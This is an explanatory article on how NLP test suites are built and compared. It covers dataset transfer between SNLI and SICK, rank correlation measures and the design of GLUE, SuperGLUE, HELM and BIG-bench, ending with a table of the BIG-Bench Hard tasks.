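# Generalisation of language systems across datasets and tasks: how test suites are built, compared and interpreted

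## Datasets, tasks, suites and the kinds of transfer

Natural language processing is the part of computer science concerned with systems that translate, classify and write human language, or answer questions about it. Researchers compare these systems by running them on fixed collections of test items and counting the correct answers. The count covers only those items, which particular people gathered in one particular way, but people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, for instance that a system can tell when one sentence follows from another.

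Whether the broader conclusion holds is a question of generalisation. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe generalisation roughly as applying knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. They reviewed 449 papers and found little agreement about what good generalisation looks like or how to test for it. Loose vocabulary makes this worse, because "task", "dataset" and "benchmark" are often used interchangeably, and a result about a dataset is then mistaken for a result about a task.

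### One task, two datasets

A task here is a kind of problem defined by its inputs and required outputs, and it exists apart from any collection of examples. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, the input is a pair of sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and the output is one of three labels: entailment, neutral or contradiction. If the premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labelled entailment because it must be true if the caption is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true of the same photo, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because it has to be false.

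The example about dogs comes from the instructions given to crowdworkers in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one sentence of each kind for each caption. Their work produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of the pairs, including every test item, four more people labelled each pair afresh, and a label stood if at least three of the five judgements agreed.

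A year earlier, *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) introduced SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with the same three labels. SICK also starts from image captions, but its makers produced the pairs by applying transformation rules to the captions, as *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) notes. Crowdworkers then labelled the pairs, whereas in SNLI a person wrote a sentence to fit a label chosen in advance.

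SNLI and SICK are datasets for the same task, collected and labelled in different ways. A dataset, or a set of them, becomes a benchmark once it has a fixed scoring rule and people use it to compare systems. A task suite is a benchmark made up of several tasks, usually with one overall score. The best-known examples are GLUE, its successor SuperGLUE and the much larger BIG-bench.

*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two things that can be tested, systems and modelling approaches, and the distinction matters for almost every result on transfer. A system is a trained model with fixed parameters, which is a function from inputs to outputs. A modelling approach is an architecture together with a training procedure, which is a function that takes a training set and returns a system. The same approach therefore produces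 one system when trained on SNLI and a different one when trained on SICK.

### What a held-out test set measures

The usual way to test a system is to split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Statisticians call items drawn in this way independent and identically distributed, and the test set is in-distribution. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (choosing settings) and 10,000 for the final test, and no caption occurs in more than one part.

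Such a split can expose a system that has merely memorised its training pairs, but not one that relies on patterns the two halves share. When Bowman and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on only 100 SNLI pairs, one of the rules it weighted most heavily was that "playing" entails "outside", because most of the photographed scenes were outdoors. The rule also works on SNLI's test set, which is based on the same sort of photograph, but it would be useless on pairs built from government reports. A regularity like this, which gives right answers without the ability being tested, is called a shortcut.

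Hupkes and colleagues describe a dataset of inputs x and labels y as a distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). In a random split, both factors are the same in training and test data. In a dataset gathered another way (out-of-distribution data), p(x) changes because the sentences are of a different kind. The second factor, p(y | x), can change too, which is more surprising because it is supposed to be the task itself. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" followed by "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they need not. SNLI's instructions refer to a single photo, which encourages workers to assume the same event. A dataset with other instructions could adopt the opposite convention, and a system that had learned SNLI's convention would lose marks there even if it had interpreted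 both sentences correctly.

Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word, on SNLI, and it labelled 77.6% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. The same system scored 46.7% on SICK, while the same approach trained on SICK's own few thousand pairs scored 71.3%. The SNLI-trained system labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected that this was because the two projects had put the labelling question to workers in subtly different ways, which would be a change in p(y | x).

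### Accuracy, chance level and F1

The percentages above are accuracies, the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers. An accuracy means little without its chance level, the score expected from random guessing. With k equally common labels, chance is 1/k, so it is 33.3% for three-way NLI and 50% for a yes-or-no version. When some labels are more common than others, a better baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent label. On SNLI the two baselines are close, at 33.3% and 34.3%.

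The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on the chance level. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two older open families, OPT and OLMo 2, on 128 NLI examples at a time and tested them on seven other datasets, with a chance level of 50% throughout. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on that dataset and 86.0% on MultiNLI, a later dataset drawn from ten genres of English. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs chosen to defeat word-matching, it scored 49.7%, which is about chance and could not have been predicted from the other two scores.

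For tasks with two unbalanced classes researchers often add the F1 score. Call one class positive. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of truly positive items that it finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When a system always gives the more common answer, F1 exposes this only if that answer is the negative one. Two paraphrase datasets in GLUE illustrate this. In the Quora Question Pairs, 63% of pairs are negative, so a system that always answers "not a paraphrase" gets 63% accuracy, but its F1 is 0 because it finds no positives. In the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, 68% of pairs are positive, so a system that always answers "paraphrase" has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.81. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports both accuracy and F1 for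 these datasets.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and the word "unseen"

After the poor result on SICK, Bowman and colleagues continued training the SNLI-trained LSTM on SICK and reached 80.8%, compared with 71.3% from training on SICK alone. Fine-tuning, the standard method from about 2018, works on the same principle but with a far broader first stage. A model first learns to predict words in a very large body of text (pretraining), then trains further on labelled examples of the target task, which changes its parameters.

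Prompting does not change a model's parameters. The experimenter writes the task into the model's input, with a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot), and reads off the answer. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, now several generations old, this way on five NLI datasets. They listed the labels as lettered choices and took the letter the model rated most probable as its answer. Zero-shot accuracy was poor on four of the five datasets. A single example raised it considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Perhaps the examples show the model how a particular dataset uses its labels, as a training set does for a fine-tuned system.

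The move from fine-tuning to prompting also changed what "unseen" means. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model on SNLI has both the training and test files and can check that they share no labelled pairs. For a prompted model, the relevant training data is everything the model was trained on. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) points out that even for most models with public parameters, nobody outside knows the exact pretraining data, and that developers usually keep the later fine-tuning data private. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that take for granted that test data differs from training data, and they found that the share of such studies was growing. Checking from outside is hard. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods on their models, and most of the results were inconclusive.

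It helps to specify what the model has not seen. A model trained on half a million sentence pairs from SNLI may never have seen the pairs in SICK's test set. SICK is then a new dataset for a familiar task, so the model's score on it is evidence about transfer between datasets but not evidence that the model can take on a new task.

### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose four systems, A to D, take tests on three datasets of the same task. The accuracies are invented.

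| System | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 88 |
| B | 85 | 54 | 84 |
| C | 80 | 51 | 77 |
| D | 75 | 49 | 79 |

Score transfer means that a system keeps about the same score on a related dataset. It fails between datasets 1 and 2, where every system loses at least 20 points, but rank transfer is perfect because the order is A, B, C, D on both. Either dataset is therefore enough for picking the best of the four systems, but somebody who has promised a client 90% accuracy would miss that target on dataset 2. Between datasets 1 and 3, scores transfer well, with none moving by more than four points, but rank transfer is imperfect because C and D change places.

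In real results, too, scores can change between datasets while the ranking of models stays the same. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced MultiNLI, compared three models: CBOW, which adds up word vectors; BiLSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions; and ESIM, which compares the two sentences word by word. They scored 80.6, 81.5 and 86.7 when trained and tested on SNLI, and 64.8, 66.9 and 72.3 when trained and tested on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI scores were roughly 15 points lower, but the models ranked in the same order.

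Those figures concern approaches, because each approach was trained afresh on each dataset. Trained systems transfer less well. When Williams and colleagues tested the three MultiNLI-trained systems on SNLI, CBOW scored 51.5, BiLSTM 50.8 and ESIM 60.7. ESIM still led, but it scored 26 points below the ESIM trained on SNLI. CBOW moved ahead of BiLSTM by 0.7 points, a difference within the range of chance on 10,000 items. An improvement in method can therefore carry over to a new dataset even though the systems it produces do not. Liu and colleagues argue that research value often lies in the approach, so they study rank transfer between approaches.

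Prompted models are usually not trained separately for each benchmark, so rank transfer concerns whether the same systems keep their order from one benchmark to another. They may not, even when the benchmarks are similar. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares GSM8K and MathQA, two collections of mathematics word problems, and finds that model rankings on the two are much more consistent when each model is first adapted to the task with reinforcement learning. Some of the disagreement under direct testing seems to come from differences in how familiar the models already were with each task.

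Cross-task generalisation is success on a task that has no examples in the training data. It can hardly be tested with a classifier fine-tuned on NLI, which can only output three labels and so cannot, for example, summarise an article. Researchers therefore began with weaker tests, according to Hupkes and colleagues, first of whether training on one task helped a model learn another, and later of how well a pretrained model adapted to many tasks with separate fine-tuning for each. Prompting made the direct test possible, because an experimenter can put almost any task into words, but it also made it hard to verify that the training data had no examples of the task.

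### Measuring how far two orders agree

Three correlation coefficients measure how closely two orderings agree. Each ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean no relationship of the kind it measures.

Pearson's r works on the scores themselves. With x and y for a system's scores on two benchmarks, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all systems,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

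The correlation coefficient r equals 1 when the data points lie on a rising straight line. A uniform drop of 20 points in the scores does not change r, so a high r is not evidence that scores transfer.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. When there are no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. Datasets 1 and 3 in the table give the orders ABCD and ABDC. C and D each shift by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

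Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree by counting the pairs of systems they put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs. The rankings ABCD and ABDC agree on five and disagree on one (C against D), so tau = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Some work reports the share of pairs in the right order, here 5/6 or 83%. Without ties, tau is twice this share minus one. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses the share alongside Spearman's rho.

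The choice of correlation coefficient affects how similar two datasets appear. Pearson's r is nearly the same between datasets 1 and 2 (0.89) as between datasets 1 and 3 (0.88), but tau is 1 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. The systems rank in the same order on datasets 1 and 2, and r is below 1 only because the gaps between systems are uneven in dataset 2.

Swapping two neighbouring systems in a ranking lowers tau more when fewer systems are compared. One swap lowers tau by about 0.33 with four systems, but by only about 0.01 with the 20 approaches that Liu and colleagues compared. As a rough guide, they count a tau above 0.8 as high, which for 20 approaches without ties means that the rankings disagree on fewer than 19 of the 190 pairs. A tau of 1 may be unattainable, because the same approach trained twice from different random starting points will not score exactly the same.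 *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) therefore correlates each benchmark with itself across repeated runs and treats the result as the ceiling for any comparison with another benchmark.

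## Selecting tasks for a suite: GLUE, SuperGLUE and HELM

An evaluator who does not trust a single dataset can test systems on several and average the results, but the average depends on which datasets are included. Suite designers must decide what the suite is for, which tasks qualify, which qualifying tasks to drop, who may see the test labels, which human score to compare with the systems' scores and how often a team may submit. Overlapping teams centred on New York University built GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) and published explanations of most of these decisions. HELM (2022), from Stanford University, is based on a different idea of what a suite should cover.

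### Purpose and tasks of GLUE

Wang and colleagues built GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, because most systems of the time handled only one task each and performed poorly on text from unfamiliar sources. They wanted high scores to require knowledge that carries over between tasks. GLUE allowed any method, including a separate model for each of its nine tasks. But several of the datasets had so little training data that the team expected a model trained on one of them alone to score worse than models that also learned from other tasks.

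GLUE uses existing datasets that researchers already regarded as challenging. It was also meant to avoid two faults of SentEval, an earlier collection. Many of SentEval's tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis, and systems had nearly solved some of the others.

The scores in the table come from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which compares crowdworkers with BigBird, the best system in May 2019. BigBird was a variant of BERT, the pretrained model that Google had released the year before. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for STS-B, which uses Pearson's r times 100, and CoLA, which uses the Matthews correlation times 100. For two classes, the Matthews correlation equals Pearson's r between predicted and true labels.

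| Dataset | What the system must decide | Training examples | Crowdworkers | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 67,000 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 80.8 | 88.2 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
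| QQP | Whether two Quora questions mean the same | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.6 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 393,000 | 92.0 | 87.9 |
| QNLI | Whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Entailment or not, mostly in news text | 2,500 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 |

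All nine GLUE tasks are in English and take a single sentence or a pair as input. Fitting existing data into that format sometimes changed the task. QNLI comes from a question-answering dataset in which a system has to find the exact answer in a paragraph, but in GLUE the system only has to decide whether a given sentence contains the answer. WNLI is a similar conversion of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of hand-made pronoun puzzles. According to Wang and colleagues, a score on either converted dataset has no systematic relation to a score on the original.

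Shared knowledge helped on at least one of the small datasets, RTE. BERT, fine-tuned on RTE's 2,500 pairs, reached 70.1%. BigBird, fine-tuned on all the sentence-pair tasks together, including MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs, reached 85.1%. Nangia and Bowman think the joint training may explain the difference. Since RTE and MultiNLI both consist of inference pairs, the gain is stronger evidence of transfer between datasets for the same task than of transfer between tasks.

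### Hidden labels and a diagnostic set

The GLUE team obtained unpublished test labels for four of the nine datasets (CoLA, QQP, MultiNLI and WNLI). Competitors ran their systems on the unlabelled test items and uploaded the predictions to a website, which returned a score for each task and the average. Teams could not train on labels they did not have, but this protection was weaker for the other five datasets, whose test labels had been public in some form.

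The team also wrote a tenth collection, which does not count towards the average. Its 550 sentence pairs are each labelled in both directions, making 1,100 inference examples. Experts built them to isolate particular phenomena such as double negation. "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not entail "I have never seen a hummingbird", but the second sentence does entail the first. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so counting shared words is little help in predicting the label. To check for other clues, the team trained classifiers to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. They scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance.

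Wang and colleagues intended GLUE's diagnostic set for analysing errors and warned against reading it as a measure of overall performance. Its human score came from experts, unlike the one for GLUE as a whole. Six language-processing researchers labelled a sample of the set and averaged 0.80 on R₃, a three-class version of the Matthews correlation.

### The human score of 87.1

To estimate human performance on GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers and gave them short instructions for each task. Each worker practised on 20 examples, with the correct answers available, and needed to get at least 65% right to continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI). The majority answer counted as the human answer, except on STS-B, where the workers' ratings were averaged. These answers were scored like any other submission and received 87.1.

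Nangia and Bowman call this estimate conservative, and the results on Quora questions support this. The workers' accuracy was nine points below BigBird's, but they had seen only 20 examples, while BigBird had seen 364,000. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels. Some of BigBird's lead may therefore come from learning how this dataset was labelled, much as the SNLI-trained systems had learned SNLI's conventions. On CoLA, the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3, about five points above the crowdworkers.

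If unclear label definitions lower human scores, people should do much better on items where the definition is clear. Nangia and Bowman tested this on the items where all five workers agreed. The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5, so easier items alone don't explain the human gain. The comparison slightly favours humans, though, because selecting items by human agreement is bound to raise their score.

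Majority voting, by contrast, raises the estimate, since the pooled answer of five people is usually better than one person's. The score of 87.1 therefore reflects briefly trained crowdworkers voting together, not a typical person or an expert. A system that is "above human" on GLUE has reproduced the dataset's labels better than that group did.

Systems soon passed the human estimate for GLUE's overall score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, 3.2 points below the human estimate. By early July, a pretrained model called XLNet had scored 88.4 and exceeded the human estimate on four of the nine tasks. On the diagnostic set, the best systems still scored 0.42, compared with 0.80 for experts. Systems still made many errors, but the main score had little room left to show improvement. A benchmark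 in that state is approaching saturation, and *SuperGLUE* concludes that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress.

### Admission to SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE kept GLUE's aim and its single average score but replaced most of the tasks. The team set six criteria for choosing them. Each task had to test understanding of English text and reasoning about it. It had to be too hard for current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. It needed existing public training data, a licence that permits research use and an automatic score that agrees well with human judgement. The team preferred simple input and output formats, because complicated ones would encourage competitors to build specialised architectures for single tasks.

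These criteria narrow what "general-purpose language understanding", the phrase in the paper's title, can mean. Requiring an automatic score excluded some text-generation tasks, because the usual metrics for them track quality poorly. The limit on difficulty for humans excluded medical notes and scientific papers. In all eight selected tasks, the system chooses among given answers.

A public call for SuperGLUE tasks brought in about 30 proposals. The team rejected many because of their licence or format. It ran a BERT baseline and a human baseline on each of the rest, and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. On a task that involved judging whether search queries were well-formed questions, BERT scored 82.3% and people scored 88.4%, a gap of about six points that the team considered too small. On PAWS, BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers scored 84%.

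PAWS was easy for a system fine-tuned on it, but the largest OPT model that Boglioni and colleagues trained on SNLI, a related dataset, did no better than chance on PAWS. SuperGLUE's filter measured only how difficult a dataset was for systems fine-tuned on it, so the filter could discard datasets that would have been good tests of transfer.

The table below lists the eight chosen tasks with scores on the test sets. BERT++ is BERT with extra training on a related dataset before fine-tuning, where a suitable one was available. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is F1 and the second is accuracy (for CB) or the percentage of exact matches (for MultiRC and ReCoRD).

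| Dataset | What the system must do | Training examples | BERT | BERT++ | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia passage | 9,427 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to the truth of an embedded clause (three-way inference) | 250 | 75.7 / 83.6 | 84.7 / 90.4 | 95.8 / 98.9 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options | 400 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
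| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer to a question as true or false, using several sentences of a paragraph | 5,100 | 70.0 / 24.0 | 70.0 / 24.1 | 81.8 / 51.9 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a statement about a news article | 101,000 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 91.7 / 91.3 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text entails another | 2,500 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
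| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 100.0 |

On average BERT scored 69.0, BERT++ 71.5 and people 89.8. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 47.1, which is a more useful baseline than zero. On WSC that strategy scores 65.1, slightly better than BERT.

The extra training in BERT++ shows where knowledge carried over from one dataset to another. For RTE, CB and BoolQ, the team first trained BERT on MultiNLI. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on RTE and 6.8 on CB, which are both inference datasets like MultiNLI, but by only 1.6 on BoolQ, which is question answering. For COPA, the team first trained BERT on SWAG, a dataset about which event plausibly comes next, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points.

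### People as a yardstick, and rules for competitors

The SuperGLUE team took human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier work. For the other four tasks, it hired crowdworkers, who practised on up to 30 examples with the answers available. Only workers who scored at or above the median in practice went on to the real items. Five of them labelled each item, and the majority label became the human answer, as on GLUE.

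The workers labelled only 100 items per task, except for WSC, where they labelled the whole test set. An accuracy of 89% on 100 items has a 95% margin of error of roughly six points either way, so a system that scores 91% on BoolQ has not clearly outperformed the workers. Even their perfect score on COPA is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Competitors could submit at most twice a day and six times a month. The limit protected the hidden labels, because every score revealed a little about them. WSC has only 146 test items, so a team with unlimited submissions could change one answer at a time, see whether the score went up, and work out every label in under 150 attempts. At six submissions a month, this would take about two years.

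Wang and colleagues also forbade developers from using the unlabelled test items, or the dictionary sentences behind WiC, whose sense labels would reveal answers. A system had to treat each test item separately. Otherwise it could, for example, link two WSC items about the same pronoun and answer yes to only one. The rules still did not require a single model to do all eight tasks.

Systems first passed SuperGLUE's human average of 89.8 in January 2021, about twenty months after the benchmark appeared. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, and a Google system that combined two models, T5 and Meena, scored 90.2. A system could pass the human average without matching people on every task, because higher scores on WiC and MultiRC, where the human scores are far from perfect, could offset lower scores on COPA and WSC, where the crowdworkers made no mistakes.

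### Does it make sense to select for difficulty?

The filter worked as intended. When SuperGLUE was released, its best baseline scored 18 points below people, while GLUE's leading system had already passed the human estimate. If every system had already scored 95 on SuperGLUE, the suite would have been useless for comparing later ones.

But the SuperGLUE team chose tasks on which BERT in particular had room to improve. Suppose two systems are equally good across all 30 proposed tasks but fail on different ones. If the builders keep the tasks on which the first system fails, the second will look better on the finished suite, though neither is better in general. BERT's scores on SuperGLUE are low partly because of this selection, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on language tasks picked without regard to its weaknesses.

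The weaknesses of one generation of models also tend to be related. Nangia and Bowman had found that BERT depends heavily on large training sets. With at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. Three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks have fewer than 600 training examples. A method that learns from less data therefore gains on several tasks at once, and what looks like broad progress in understanding may be a single improvement that raises three scores.

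Selecting difficult tasks seems reasonable if the aim is to compare next year's systems. But it is a poor way to estimate how well a system handles language tasks overall, because it removes the tasks that systems already do well. Some critics doubt that any suite can represent general understanding.

### HELM's grid

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) first described everything the suite would ideally cover and then chose which parts to include. Earlier suites were collections of datasets, and readers could not easily tell what was missing from them.

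The basic unit in HELM is a scenario, which combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, who produced it and when. Examples of scenarios are toxicity detection in Arabic tweets and question answering over doctors' clinical notes in English. To choose tasks, the HELM team went through the subject areas of a large 2022 conference on language processing and kept the tasks it considered user-facing: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. It added a mix of text-classification problems to represent rarer uses.

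This criterion excluded natural language inference from HELM's core, because people rarely use an application to label sentence pairs. Four of GLUE's nine datasets are natural language inference tasks. The two teams chose differently because GLUE's builders wanted evidence of understanding and HELM's wanted evidence about use, not because they disagreed about the quality of the data. A task can serve one of these purposes well and the other hardly at all.

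The second axis of the grid lists HELM's seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Sixteen core scenarios and seven metrics make 112 cells, and the team measured 98 of them. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks.

HELM's grid shows which areas the suite leaves untested. The team tried to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately, since covering them in combination would have needed far more datasets than exist. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering. The team also didn't filter scenarios by difficulty, so some were very easy or very hard. Many models were already accurate on film reviews, while one of the most accurate models scored 50.1% on toxic comments, about chance.

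HELM's more lasting contribution may be testing every model in the same way. Before HELM, models had published results on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no dataset in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models with five worked examples in the prompt and raised the average to 96.0%. Uniform conditions may still favour some models, because scores can depend heavily on how a model is prompted. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model OPT scored 79.1% when each option came in a separate prompt without examples, and 30.2% when all the options came together in a prompt with five examples.

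### How HELM changed

The full grid was expensive, and Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) soon cut it down in *HELM Lite*. They dropped information retrieval because of its cost, calibration because many newer models no longer provided probabilities, and the robustness and fairness tests because the results had correlated well with accuracy. They added medical exam questions, legal tasks and translation, and moved safety to a separate project.

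The last of those cuts is debatable. In the original HELM, the third most accurate model on a set of questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team altered the inputs slightly. A high correlation across all models does not rule out such exceptions, and a suite without the altered inputs cannot detect them.

By 2025 Stanford CRFM's leaderboard for general ability was HELM Capabilities. Its scenarios include GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro, IFEval (following instructions) and WildBench (requests from real users), according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*. Difficulty had also become a reason for choosing tasks again. When CRFM built a leaderboard for very long inputs in September 2025, it favoured recent benchmarks and noted that models had not yet saturated many of them. On one of the five tasks, models must reproduce a particular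 reply from a long conversation full of near-identical requests, and the best score was 0.256 out of 1.

Holding conditions equal had also become harder. For its Arabic leaderboard of December 2025, the group switched off the "thinking" mode in which newer models reason at length before answering, and excluded models that cannot work without it. This made the comparison fairer among the remaining models but less complete.

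HELM stopped active development on 1 June 2026. Volunteers still maintain the code, but Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on the leaderboards. Anyone who wants HELM results for a later model has to run the scenarios themselves, and some may break when the outside services they depend on change.

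## Building a suite of hundreds of tasks and choosing a subset: BIG-bench

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (2022), left most of the choice of tasks to its contributors, whereas small teams chose the tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE and HELM. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. Contributors came from Google, OpenAI and the wider AI and software communities. The project aimed to test large language models and extrapolate the abilities of later ones.

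### What breadth gains and costs

BIG-bench tasks cover linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, biology, physics, social bias and software development, among other subjects. In one task, a model has to pick the small change that makes a name funny, and the correct answer for the band Whitesnake is "whitesnape". In another, it has to work out whether following a list of turns and steps leads back to the starting point.

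Most of these tasks would probably not have qualified for SuperGLUE, which required existing public training data. BIG-bench tested models by prompting, so a contributor needed only test items and perhaps a few worked examples. The organisers put a marker string in the task files to help developers keep those files out of training data.

Having so many tasks makes the overall score less sensitive to faults in any one dataset. Faulty labels in one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks affect an eighth of the overall score, whereas each of BIG-bench's 204 tasks contributes only about half a percent. Researchers can also use a large collection to study how tasks relate to one another, which is hard to do with eight.

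But a broad suite may not be representative. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, point out that BIG-bench's tasks come from the research community and may not match what people ask of language models. Averaging over many tasks tends to cancel out random faults in single tasks, but it doesn't remove a bias that many contributors share, such as a taste for puzzles.

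Quality is also harder to control. When Ye and colleagues analysed BIG-bench's published results, they kept only 134 of the 204 tasks. They dropped, among others, tasks with fewer than 100 examples and tasks on which every model scored zero. With 100 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the smallest tasks can distinguish only between models whose accuracies differ widely.

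Running every available task is expensive, so developers usually test a new model on only some of them. Ye and colleagues complain that this choice is often arbitrary. Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) had already reported the same problem across the field.

Human experts also worked through the tasks to check them and provide a human score. Kearns writes that they did this for every task, but they must have missed some, because a later selection from BIG-bench had to exclude tasks without a human score. That selection compared models with the average rater, which is in one respect an easier standard to beat than GLUE's human score, which came from a majority vote.

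### BIG-Bench Hard: keeping the difficult tasks

BIG-Bench Hard (2022) is a subset of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which models still trailed people. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the five filters that produced it. The builders removed

- tasks with more than three subtasks (versions of a task that differ, for example, in the number of objects to track);
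- tasks with fewer than 103 examples, presumably so that 100 would remain after three had gone into the prompt;
- tasks without a human score;
- tasks scored by anything other than multiple choice or an exact match with the correct answer;
- tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

Only the last filter concerns difficulty. The other four make the suite easier to run and score, and they exclude tasks regardless of difficulty. A task that asked for a long explanation would have been excluded even if models did badly on it. BIG-Bench Hard therefore contains the hard tasks among those that were convenient to test, which may not be the hardest in BIG-bench.

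The subset has at most 250 items from each subtask, 6,511 in all. The table below lists its 23 tasks. The last column gives the largest number of answer options for each task on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models for which the tasks were converted to multiple choice. These numbers come from Kearns, who used 19 of the tasks in a factor analysis. A dash marks the other four.

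| Task | What the model must do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | Evaluate a formula made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not" | 2 |
| Causal judgement | Say how a typical person would judge cause or intention in a story | 2 |
| Date understanding | Work out a date from a few sentences | 6 |
| Disambiguation QA | Say whom a pronoun refers to, or that it is ambiguous | 3 |
| Dyck languages | Complete a sequence of nested brackets | – |
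| Formal fallacies | Decide whether an argument is deductively valid | 2 |
| Geometric shapes | Name the shape that a line of graphics code draws | 11 |
| Hyperbaton | Pick the phrase with its adjectives in the right order | 2 |
| Logical deduction | Work out the order of several objects from clues | 7 |
| Movie recommendation | Pick a film similar to the ones given | 6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculate the value of a long expression | – |
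| Navigate | Decide whether a series of steps leads back to the start | 2 |
| Object counting | Count the things of one kind in a list | 19 |
| Penguins in a table | Answer a question about a small table | 5 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | Answer a question about the colours of objects on a surface | 18 |
| Ruin names | Pick the humorous one-character change to a name | 6 |
| Salient translation error detection | Identify the error in a translation | – |
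| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic one of two sentences | 2 |
| Sports understanding | Decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 2 |
| Temporal sequences | Work out when a person was free | 4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Say who holds what after a series of swaps | 7 |
| Web of lies | Decide whether the last person in a chain tells the truth | 2 |
| Word sorting | Put a list of words in order | – |

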